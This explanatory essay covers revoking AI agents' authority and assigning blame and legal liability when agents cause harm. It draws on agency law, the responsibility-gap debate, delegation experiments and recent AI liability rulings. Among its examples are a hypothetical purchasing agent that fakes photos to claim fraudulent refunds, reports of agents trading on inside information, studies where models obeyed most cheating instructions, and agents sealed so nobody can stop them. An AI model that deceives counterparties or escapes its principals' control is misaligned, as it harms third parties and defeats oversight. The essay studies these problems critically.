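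The power still ended when Rousmanier died. Hunt had to sign the bill of sale in Rousmanier's name, and Marshall thought it absurd for a dead man to transfer a ship. The power would have survived if Hunt had held an interest "in the thing itself", meaning part-ownership of the ships, because then he could have sold them in his own name. A right to be repaid from the proceeds was not enough. In 1828 the Court also refused to grant Hunt relief for his lawyer's mistake.

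The modern rule is better for lenders. The American Law Institute calls this kind of power a "power given as security" and lets it survive the giver's death if the debt does. Hunt could probably have sold the ships under this rule. The power must protect the holder's property or secure a duty other than the ordinary duties between principal and agent. It ends when the debtor repays the debt or the person it protects gives it up.

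Irrevocability here protects the lender, or a third person for whom the lender holds the power, rather than an agent's wish to keep the role. Even a human agent who expects to earn commission from buying next year's flour has no claim to keep the role, because every paid agent could make the same argument and no principal could then dismiss any of them.

Existing AI agents have no comparable claim. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) observes that AI agents derive no private benefit from the access they use on a user's behalf. The law also does not let an AI agent own property or lend money, so nobody can owe it a debt that needs securing. If the law allowed both, an agent that had lent the bakery 2,000 euros could need security for the loan, like any other lender.

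The company behind an agent may have a stronger case for permanent access. Zhang and Xu describe how agent providers invest in adapting their software to a particular platform and can lose that investment if the platform blocks them. But Zhang and Xu want to protect the user's choice of agent from the platform, and still let the user withdraw the agent's access. A provider that fears losing customers can ask for a minimum fee or a notice period instead of permanent access to their accounts.

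Software can also carry out an irrevocable power that belongs to a person. Suppose the mill supplies 2,000 euros of flour on credit, and in return the owner lets a program collect 200 euros a month from the bakery's account until the debt is paid. If the owner could cancel the permission after the first delivery, the mill might refuse credit. Some blockchain lending contracts already work similarly, in that a borrower locks up cryptocurrency as security and the contract can sell it if its value falls too far.

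A stronger argument for unstoppable programs comes from people who deposit money in them. They may prefer a contract that its developer cannot change, because a developer who could change it could steal their deposits. Depositors have a real interest in irrevocability, and the money they want to protect is their own. That interest justifies preventing the developer from taking the money, but it does not require making the program impossible to stop. For example, a contract could let depositors withdraw their own money after a shutdown.

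### Control from beyond the grave

A lender's power ends when the debt does, but a property owner may want to control what happens to the property for centuries. Suppose the bakery owner leaves the building to a daughter and her heirs for as long as it remains a bakery, and after that to a nephew and his heirs. The building could stop being a bakery next year or in 2300, so nobody would know when the nephew's family might take over, and the daughter's descendants would struggle to sell it or borrow against it.

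The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from the seventeenth century, invalidates the gift to the nephew. Under the traditional rule, a future interest is valid only if it is certain, when the owner creates it, to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive at that time. The nephew's interest could take effect centuries later, so it is invalid even if the daughter closes the bakery next year.

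Lawmakers have since relaxed the rule. England now allows 125 years for most new trusts, and many US states have adopted much longer periods or abolished the rule for some trusts. South Dakota lets families keep wealth in trust indefinitely. The law therefore permits some long-lasting control. But a trust has a trustee, whom the beneficiaries can sue and a court can replace, whereas an agent with a sealed wallet may have nobody in that position.

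The law of trusts has a closer parallel to an agent that works for a dead person. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English court held that a non-charitable trust must have somebody who can ask a court to enforce it. Such a trust therefore usually fails if it benefits no identifiable person. Courts make a few exceptions, such as money for maintaining a grave, but limit how long these can last. The volunteer who wanted an agent to retouch their photos forever was asking for something similar, since no beneficiary could complain if the agent did it badly.

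Corporations can also outlive their founders. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature tried to take control of Dartmouth College by rewriting the charter it had received in 1769. The trustees resisted, and in 1819 the Supreme Court decided in their favour. Marshall, who also wrote this opinion, treated the charter as a contract that the US Constitution protected from state interference. A state might therefore be unable to change the powers of a corporation it had created.

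Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with the result, suggested that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when it granted one. States began writing that power into charters, general laws and constitutions. Massachusetts used it in 1872 to repeal the charter of a Boston freight railway, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Greenwood v. Freight Company*. The company lost its right to operate but kept the contracts and property it had lawfully acquired. Similarly, when an owner revokes an agent's permission, the agent's earlier purchases remain valid.

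For AI agents, the most useful lesson from these charters is that a power to intervene has to be reserved at the start. New Hampshire could not later give itself the right to amend Dartmouth's charter, just as a developer cannot add an off switch to an unchangeable smart contract after publishing it. A legislature can rely on courts and police to enforce a power it has reserved, but a clause reserving the right to stop an agent is useless unless someone holds a key that can stop it.

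Reserved powers can also do harm. Dartmouth's trustees had good reason to fear a legislature that wanted to replace them, and a thief who steals a developer's key could take over every agent it controls. Safeguards include requiring several people to approve a change and separating the power to stop an agent from the power to spend its money.

### Hobbes and Locke

Political philosophers have disagreed about whether a whole society can take back the power it has granted. In Hobbes's *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), people escape a violent life without government by agreeing with one another to obey a sovereign. Each of them accepts everything the sovereign does as their own act. The sovereign promises them nothing in return, and so cannot forfeit power by breaking a promise. If some subjects alleged a breach and others denied it, no judge could settle the dispute,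 and they would return to fighting.

Hobbes held that people cannot give up the right to defend their own lives, and that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. But he thought even a bad government was far better than civil war.

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argued that rulers hold political power in trust. If they try to seize people's property or enslave them, they forfeit that power, and it returns to the people. Locke also argued that people may act before a tyranny is complete, since a right to escape is of little use once they are enslaved. He answered the objection that this would encourage constant rebellion by arguing that people are slow to abandon familiar institutions. They put up with many mistakes and revolt only after "a long train of abuses".

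Like Hobbes's sovereign, an AI agent makes no promise to the people who authorise it, so it cannot break one. But Hobbes's main reason for permanent authority, that people without a sovereign would fall back into war, does not apply to the agent. A bakery owner who dismisses an agent only has to order the flour some other way. Hobbes also held that subjects must obey a sovereign only while it can protect them, and this limit would count against an agent that no longer did anything for the people who had authorised it.

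Locke's view fits better, but it lets citizens remove a government only after a serious breach of trust, whereas agency law lets a bakery owner dismiss a good agent for no reason. The difference makes sense because removing a government affects everyone who lives under it. An AI agent shared by thousands of people is in between, since shutting it down for one unhappy user would take it away from the rest. Each user should be free to leave, but closing the whole service may need a better reason and a fair way to decide.

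Hobbes's problem also arose in software when Ethereum's users disagreed about reversing the DAO theft and no judge had authority over both groups. They could split peacefully because each group kept its own copy of the transaction record, whereas two groups cannot each keep the whole of a country's territory.

### Fitting the old rules to software

A human buyer has good reasons to stop buying when the owner revokes their authority. People who act as agents implicitly guarantee that they have authority, so a dismissed buyer who keeps ordering flour could be sued by the mill and lose their reputation. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose. The law also assumes that the owner can notify a particular person, but an AI agent may have been copied many times before the notice arrives.

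Revoking an agent's permissions is less certain to work if the agent can be copied. Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, an unregistered copy would have no valid credential, so participating businesses would refuse to deal with it. But the copy could keep running on other hardware and deal with anyone who did not check for a credential.

In other ways, software is easier to control than a person. A dismissed buyer can still order flour on the bakery's account if the mill trusts a familiar face. Desai and Riedl point out that an AI agent cannot buy anything online without the seller's cooperation. If the seller's system checks for revoked tokens, the order fails whatever the agent intends. Revocation could therefore be more reliable for AI agents than for people, as long as sellers check.

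The duty to give notice carries over well to AI agents, but a marketplace should do most of the notifying. It already has a list of the sellers that have accepted the agent's orders, and could notify all of them as soon as the owner revokes the agent's permission. Sellers who know the agent only by reputation are harder to reach. They would need a place to check whether its permission is still valid, and a legal reason to check.

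An expiry date can make it unnecessary to notify sellers that an agent's permission has ended. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a user lets an agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times, after which the permission ends automatically. If sellers can see the end time, they cannot reasonably believe that the agent still has permission afterwards, so its apparent authority ends along with its actual authority. Authority to perform a single act also ends once the act is done, even if nobody sends a notice. An owner who wants one sack of flour should therefore authorize that purchase alone rather than grant a weekly budget.

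Permissions that the giver cannot withdraw should be rare, and the law of security suggests a test for them: each should protect a named person and end when that person's claim ends. The mill's right to collect 200 euros a month would pass, because it protects a named creditor and stops once the bakery has paid for the flour. An agent such as TEE_HEE, sealed to demonstrate its independence, would fail, because nobody would lose money or property they were owed if someone switched it off.

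## Whether anyone is to blame when an agent does harm

Suppose the bakery owner tells the agent to keep the cost of flour down. The agent finds that the mill refunds damp deliveries without asking for the flour back. It reports that three dry deliveries arrived damp, attaches photographs it has generated, and collects 600 euros. Neither the owner nor the company that developed the agent ordered or foresaw this fraud. A human buyer who did the same would be to blame, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame when the buyer is a machine, even if the law makes somebody repay the mill.

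### The argument for a gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) named the problem. It starts with ordinary machines, where control passes from the manufacturer to the user because the manual explains what to expect. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is at fault and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay.

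Matthias expects machines that keep learning while in use to make such cases much more common. A lift system that adapts to the traffic in its building has to try things out, and some of its attempts will be mistakes. If it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and the executive misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. If the system is a neural network, engineers cannot inspect what it has learned and can only test it and watch what it does.

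The argument has three premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. The makers and users of learning machines lack that knowledge and control over some of what the machines do.
3. The machines themselves cannot deserve blame.

So there is some harm for which nobody deserves blame. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to change its moral practice and laws.

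Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war and drew the opposite conclusion. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that this could happen. If the aircraft learns from experience, blaming them would also be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that miss, but Sparrow thinks this doesn't extend to a commander whose weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander no longer controls the choice.

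As for the aircraft, Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and that punishment requires suffering real enough that we would owe the machine an apology if it turned out to be innocent. Penalties might still change how an agent behaves, as Arbel and colleagues propose, but that would not mean the agent deserved them.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but understand too little to be blamed. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

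### How much foresight blame requires

Critics dispute each premise. *Find the Gap* (2024) objects that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of their own actions. If that excused them, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. The paper defends blame partly because it teaches people to act more responsibly. A driver who forgets to check a mirror did not choose to forget, but blame may make the driver check next time.

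*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) challenges the premise about makers and users. In one example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but is still to blame for not taking more care. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or meant any harm. Königs does not rule this out, but asks those who believe in gaps to identify conduct that would be blameless with an autonomous machine and blameworthy with an ordinary one.

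Much of the disagreement depends on whether a person must foresee the particular harm to be blamed for it, or only the kind of harm. Matthias rejects the second view in a footnote, arguing that statistics do not help decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift will. Requiring people to foresee the particular harm seems too strict. Drunk drivers cannot know whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone, but we blame them because they knew the risk was high.

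Other critics accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but deny that this leaves a gap in responsibility. The best-known example is Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) describes Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, nobody is a suitable target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand one. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly hold that such harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real task is to keep the risk from these machines morally acceptable.

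The dilemma is valid, but it would not satisfy the mill, which has lost 600 euros to what looks like a deliberate fraud. Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that it makes no sense to speak of a responsibility gap that troubles nobody. Tigard's suggestion that we can hold designers to account afterwards is also difficult to put into practice. *Mele’s Digital Zygote* (2025) asks how anyone could be sure that the harm came from something the designers did, given how opaque neural networks are. It adds that fixing a network after it malfunctions does not stop developers from releasing unsafe ones.

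A few philosophers reject the premise that machines cannot deserve blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that they can, but also notes that people in this debate mean different things by "responsibility". Sparrow mainly asks who can deserve punishment, while others ask who has a duty to explain. The bakery's agent could probably explain its false complaints if the mill asked, but the mill would still have no one to resent.

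Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps may be welcome. If a choice is tragic because every option wrongs somebody, leaving it to a machine could spare a person the guilt of making it. The bakery's fraud was not such a choice, since the agent could have paid for the flour.

### Testing the argument on the bakery

Whether there is a gap in the bakery case depends on details the story leaves out. If the owner had read that this agent sometimes invents complaints and kept letting it claim refunds unsupervised, the owner was careless. If the developer's own tests had found one false claim in every thousand and it released the agent without adding a check, the developer deserves blame, even though nobody there had heard of this bakery or this mill.

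Developers can no longer easily claim that nobody could have imagined an agent breaking the law. Researchers have already seen AI agents trade on inside information while pursuing a profit, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an agent with a legal goal might commit a crime to reach it. Each public incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so this excuse should weaken over time.

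In one version of the case, nobody is to blame for the fraud. The developer tested the agent thoroughly and told customers about the remaining risk. The owner followed the instructions, capped the refunds the agent could claim and checked its messages every Friday. The agent sent the false complaints on a Monday, four days before the next check. This resembles a brake failure in a well-maintained car, except that fraud is normally a person's deliberate act, so people expect to find a culprit.

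Even then, the owner would be to blame for keeping the 600 euros after discovering on Friday where they came from. The owner may also owe the mill money without deserving blame, as with the unwanted rye flour. So there can be harm for which no one is to blame, but only in a narrow range of cases, and even then the mill need not lose money.

Ownerless agents are a harder case. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that if such an agent harms somebody years after its owner's death, a search for a responsible person would fail. But a person who released the agent without any means of stopping it may well have been reckless, and dying does not change that. The victim may therefore have someone to blame but nobody to hold accountable, because the dead cannot explain themselves or pay.

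Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the debate has focused too much on blame, or culpability. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could fail in the bakery case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Everyone took reasonable care |
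| Moral accountability | Explaining one's actions to others | The owner cannot tell the mill why the complaints went out |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their actions to the public | A consumer office rejects the mill's report using software its staff do not understand |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm in advance | Nobody at the developer thinks false claims are their job to prevent |

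Separating these failures is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A detailed log would let the owner explain the complaints, but it would not put anyone at fault for them. The last row may matter most in practice. If no one at the developer looks for false claims, the company is careless, and by Königs's reasoning somebody is to blame. Some apparent gaps in blame may therefore exist because people neglected a duty that nobody assigned to them.

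### Many hands

In other cases several people are to blame, but outsiders cannot work out who did what. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. The software had errors, and the manufacturer had left out mechanical safety locks that earlier models had. Operators had grown used to overriding error messages that appeared many times a day. When hospitals reported injuries, the company at first insisted that an overdose was impossible.

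Avoidable mistakes by many people explain the Therac-25 accidents, without any need for a theory of learning machines. Each person could point to someone else's mistakes. Nissenbaum described other habits that made it easier to shift blame, including treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. Software companies also claimed ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them.

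AI agents increase the number of people and organizations involved in a harm. For a crash involving a partly automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count the driver, the car manufacturer, two software companies, the other drivers whose data trained the system, and the bodies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The bakery's agent might run on one company's model and another's framework. It could also have hired someone through RentAHuman to photograph wet sacks of flour instead of generating the pictures. Krook points out that people hired this way may not know they are helping to commit a crime. The photographer might believe the pictures were for a leaflet about storing food.

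An investigation can in principle solve a problem of many hands by finding out who was at fault, but if everyone acted reasonably, there is no culprit to find. It would help to know what each company's tests had shown and which warnings it had passed on. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, gives a similar answer to Sparrow, arguing that responsibility for an autonomous weapon can be divided along the military chain of command. This suits an army because every officer has a known superior and defined duties. The companies behind a purchasing agent often have no such hierarchy, and each may refuse to show the others its records.

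### Blame in the wrong place, or nowhere

If blame is hard to share out fairly, it may fall on whoever was closest to the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

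One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots became confused and stalled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. But automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

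The same could happen at the bakery if the agent's developer required a human to approve every complaint. Suppose a shop assistant has to do this between customers, sees only a convincing photograph and presses "approve". When the fraud is discovered, the log shows that the assistant approved the complaint. The developer then has someone to blame, even though the assistant had very little control. Approval is a real safeguard only if the person has the time and information to judge the request and can refuse it without getting into trouble. That is probably true of a shopper who approves a 30-dollar shirt, but probably not of someone who approves 200 requests a day.

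Blame can also disappear into what Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls an "accountability sink", an arrangement that stops complaints about a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. For example, an airline overbooks a flight, and a staff member at the gate turns a passenger away. The staff member did not write the policy and cannot make an exception, and the passenger's complaints do not reach anyone who can.

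Software makes such arrangements easy to build. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) describes an applicant who has been turned down by a computer, cannot argue with it, and may not know whom else to petition. The mill would be in a similar position if it reported the false complaints to the developer and reached only a customer service agent with no authority to return money.

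An accountability sink can exist without a responsibility gap. If an airline overbooks flights and forbids gate staff to make exceptions, somebody chose that policy and may deserve blame even if no passenger ever learns their name. The airline could easily change this by giving one person at the airport the power to overrule the policy. Companies may be reluctant because exceptions cost money and a fixed rule protects staff from pressure to favour friends or the loudest customers.

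### Experiments on delegation and honesty

*Shifting the Blame* (2012), by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, tested whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. The experiment put people into groups of four. One person could give everyone 5 points, or take 9, give 9 to a second person and leave the other two with 1 each. The first person could also let the second make this choice. Afterwards, one of the two people who stood to lose could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

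The first person received most of the punishment when they chose the unfair split themselves. When they delegated and the second person chose it, the second person received most of the punishment, though the first had gained just as much and could have prevented it. The prospect of punishment also gave people a strong reason to delegate. In another laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

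*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who delegate. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some of those who used the program gave it a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3". Others chose honest or dishonest examples to train it on, or turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

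| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through exact rules | about 75% |
| Through training examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Part of the drop in the last row may come from the dial, because anyone who set it even one notch from the honest end towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers that people or their programs reported, so the dial does not explain all of the drop.

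Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. An honest owner would find it much harder to type "tell the mill that dry flour is damp" than "keep the cost of flour down". This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers also asked participants about their moral feelings and found no clear pattern in the answers.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. They were no more likely to ask the AI agents to cheat than the human ones. A fourth study repeated the comparison with a task in which earnings were taxed and the tax went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied more often, carrying out about 95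 per cent of these instructions in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

A human assistant who refuses to lie is therefore a safeguard that an owner may lose by switching to an AI agent. Warnings restored some of this protection. A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the rolls and was placed at the end of the user's own instructions. But an owner would have to think of each kind of fraud to forbid it, which is difficult when the concern is fraud that nobody foresaw.

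These results cannot show how often deployed agents commit fraud. Developers have since replaced all the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and newer ones may refuse more or less often. Participants could gain at most 25 cents in the die task, and they had no customers to lose and no risk of prosecution. A real owner has more to gain from cheating but also more to fear, especially since the agent's instructions may be on record. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

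The experiments also concern people who want an agent to cheat, or at least don't rule it out. The owner who is horrified to find 600 euros from the mill is a different case, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this in a game where everyone in a group may lose their money unless the members together pay enough into a common fund. Participants had a reason to want a generous agent, because they would share in the loss. The owner of a purchasing agent has less reason to want an honest agent if the mill loses the money when the agent lies.

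## Who answers in law today, and the Hugging Face case

A court can make the bakery owner repay the mill's 600 euros without deciding whether anyone deserves blame, because most legal systems require people to return money paid to them by mistake. But the mill can bring this claim only against whoever received the money. If the bakery's sub-agent crashes a second mill's website, nobody gains anything, so the second mill has to show that a person or company is liable for its loss. Few countries have liability rules written for AI agents, so the second mill would have to rely on law that courts developed for people, tools and goods.

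### Negligence, employers, products and contracts

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. A California Legislature analysis of a 2025 bill summarised the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. For the crashed website, a court might ask whether the owner had set sensible limits and whether the developer had tested the agent for runaway requests.

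Negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person, so an honest effort may not be enough. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire, and it burned down a neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person. People can therefore be liable for negligence even when philosophers might see a responsibility gap. But if everyone was careful, the victim bears the loss. Courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a special relationship, and the second mill has never dealt with the bakery.

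Employers have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful themselves. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival, although the company had expressly forbidden this. The company was still liable because the driver had been doing his job, however badly. If a human buyer had defrauded the mill while buying flour for the bakery, the bakery's owner would probably be liable in the same way.

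This rule applies only when an employee has committed a wrong for which the law can hold the employer liable. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the legal sense or commit a legal wrong. The mill would instead have to prove that the owner or the developer was careless. A supplier can therefore have a weaker claim for damages after a bakery replaces its buyer with software, even though the harm is the same. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it, but no settled rule requires them to.

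Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was not careless. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. An order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped five suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco into one proceeding. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit that claims both strict liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claim could still succeed.

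In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, law professor Robin Feldman says the core question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. An agent that places orders is much less like a library than a chatbot that answers questions is. But product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it would rarely help a mill that has only lost money.

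A contract can cover financial losses, but usually only between the people who signed it. The bakery owner could sue the agent's supplier for breaking a promise about how the agent would behave, unless the supplier's terms exclude or cap its liability. The second mill has no contract with either of them.

### Moffatt and California's AB 316

Some companies have tried to avoid liability by treating their AI as separate from themselves. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot told him he could claim the discount after travelling, but linked to a page on the airline's website that said otherwise. Moffatt relied on the chatbot when he booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada refused him the discount.

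In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded an Air Canada customer 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and negligently gave him false information through its chatbot, and that he lost money by relying on it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). It regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and the airline as responsible for everything on it.

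The decision is persuasive, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The facts were also simple, since one company ran the chatbot on its own website for its customers. The tribunal did not have to consider a program that harms a stranger or relies on several companies.

California has since put a similar principle into a statute. The law, known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*). Under it, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

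AB 316 removes one defence but does not give victims a new claim, so they still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* therefore describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

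Defendants could use the remaining defences to make much of the argument that the law bars. If California law applied to the bakery, the owner could not argue in defence that the agent had invented the false complaints by itself. But the owner could argue that no reasonable person would have expected a purchasing agent to commit fraud. Both arguments rest on the same facts, so judges will have to decide when a claim about foreseeability amounts to the banned defence.

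### Europe's directive and Singapore's framework

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under rules from 1985. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay parts of the EU's AI Act did not change the directive's date. If a government misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

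A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after sale from software it still controls, including updates. The maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lift could not escape liability merely by blaming what the lift had learned.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may have to show only that a defect was likely.

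These rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. If a defective agent deleted a family's only copies of their photos, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. The directive would not cover the mill's 600 euros or the second mill's lost orders, because these are purely financial losses. The Commission also proposed a directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

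In January 2026, Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access, decide in advance which actions need human approval, and divide responsibilities clearly among staff and outside suppliers. It holds that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. The framework is voluntary and gives victims no new right to sue, though a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

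### Traffic tickets for driverless cars

California has already closed one small gap in the law on who is responsible for a machine. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Under state law, tickets for moving violations went to the driver, and the car had none, so the officers could only report the problem to the company. Parking tickets go to a vehicle's registered owner, and San Francisco gave Waymo 589 of them in 2024.

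AB 1777, a law in effect since July 2026, lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no set fine, but the department can restrict the company's permit.

Lawmakers could fix this easily by naming the manufacturer as the recipient of the notice, because everybody knew which company ran the car. The same fix would not work for an agent that nobody can trace.

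### Long chains, missing logs and operators without money

Liability becomes harder to assign when several parties contribute to one act. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user who lives outside Japan asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases. The user could have chosen not to let an unreliable system spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and a court might hold liable a party that could not reasonably have prevented the purchase.

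Some laws let a victim avoid this argument. In California, a victim can usually collect compensation for all of their financial losses from any one defendant at fault, who must then seek the others' shares from them. The EU directive has a similar rule. But the victim still has to prove that at least one of the companies is liable.

Courts have sometimes relaxed even that requirement. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court required all of them to explain their conduct. A court might treat the companies in a delegation chain the same way. However, the hospital staff had all taken charge of an unconscious patient, whereas the agent's suppliers may never have heard of the person it harmed.

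Missing logs create a similar problem. A court can penalise a company for destroying records, but often only if the company should already have expected a lawsuit. By then, the records of an agent that ran for a few minutes may be gone. Courts occasionally accept the accident itself as enough evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not prove what had gone wrong, but the court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Judges may hesitate to reason this way about AI agents, which can make strange mistakes even when their developers have taken care.

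A victim who proves their case may still go unpaid if the operator has no money. The operator could be a hobbyist, like the person behind MJ Rathbun, or a company set up without assets. The EU directive lets a victim claim against an importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. It allows but does not require governments to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside any business, so somebody harmed by a hobbyist's agent may have no claim against the volunteers who wrote its code.

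Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic AI system causes, a principle that would cover all of these cases. "Human entity" includes companies but not an AI system by itself. They reason that people take more precautions when they expect to answer for the harm. They suggest agreeing on good practices for developers, deployers and users, so that a court can see who departed from them.

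Present law does not fully meet this principle, because a victim can go uncompensated when everyone was careful. Good practices would not solve this problem, since everyone would already have followed them. Making one party liable regardless of fault would solve it, but that party could become the kind of scapegoat Elish describes unless it could also prevent the harm or insure against it. The principle also excludes indirect harms and cannot make a bankrupt operator pay.

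### The break-in at Hugging Face

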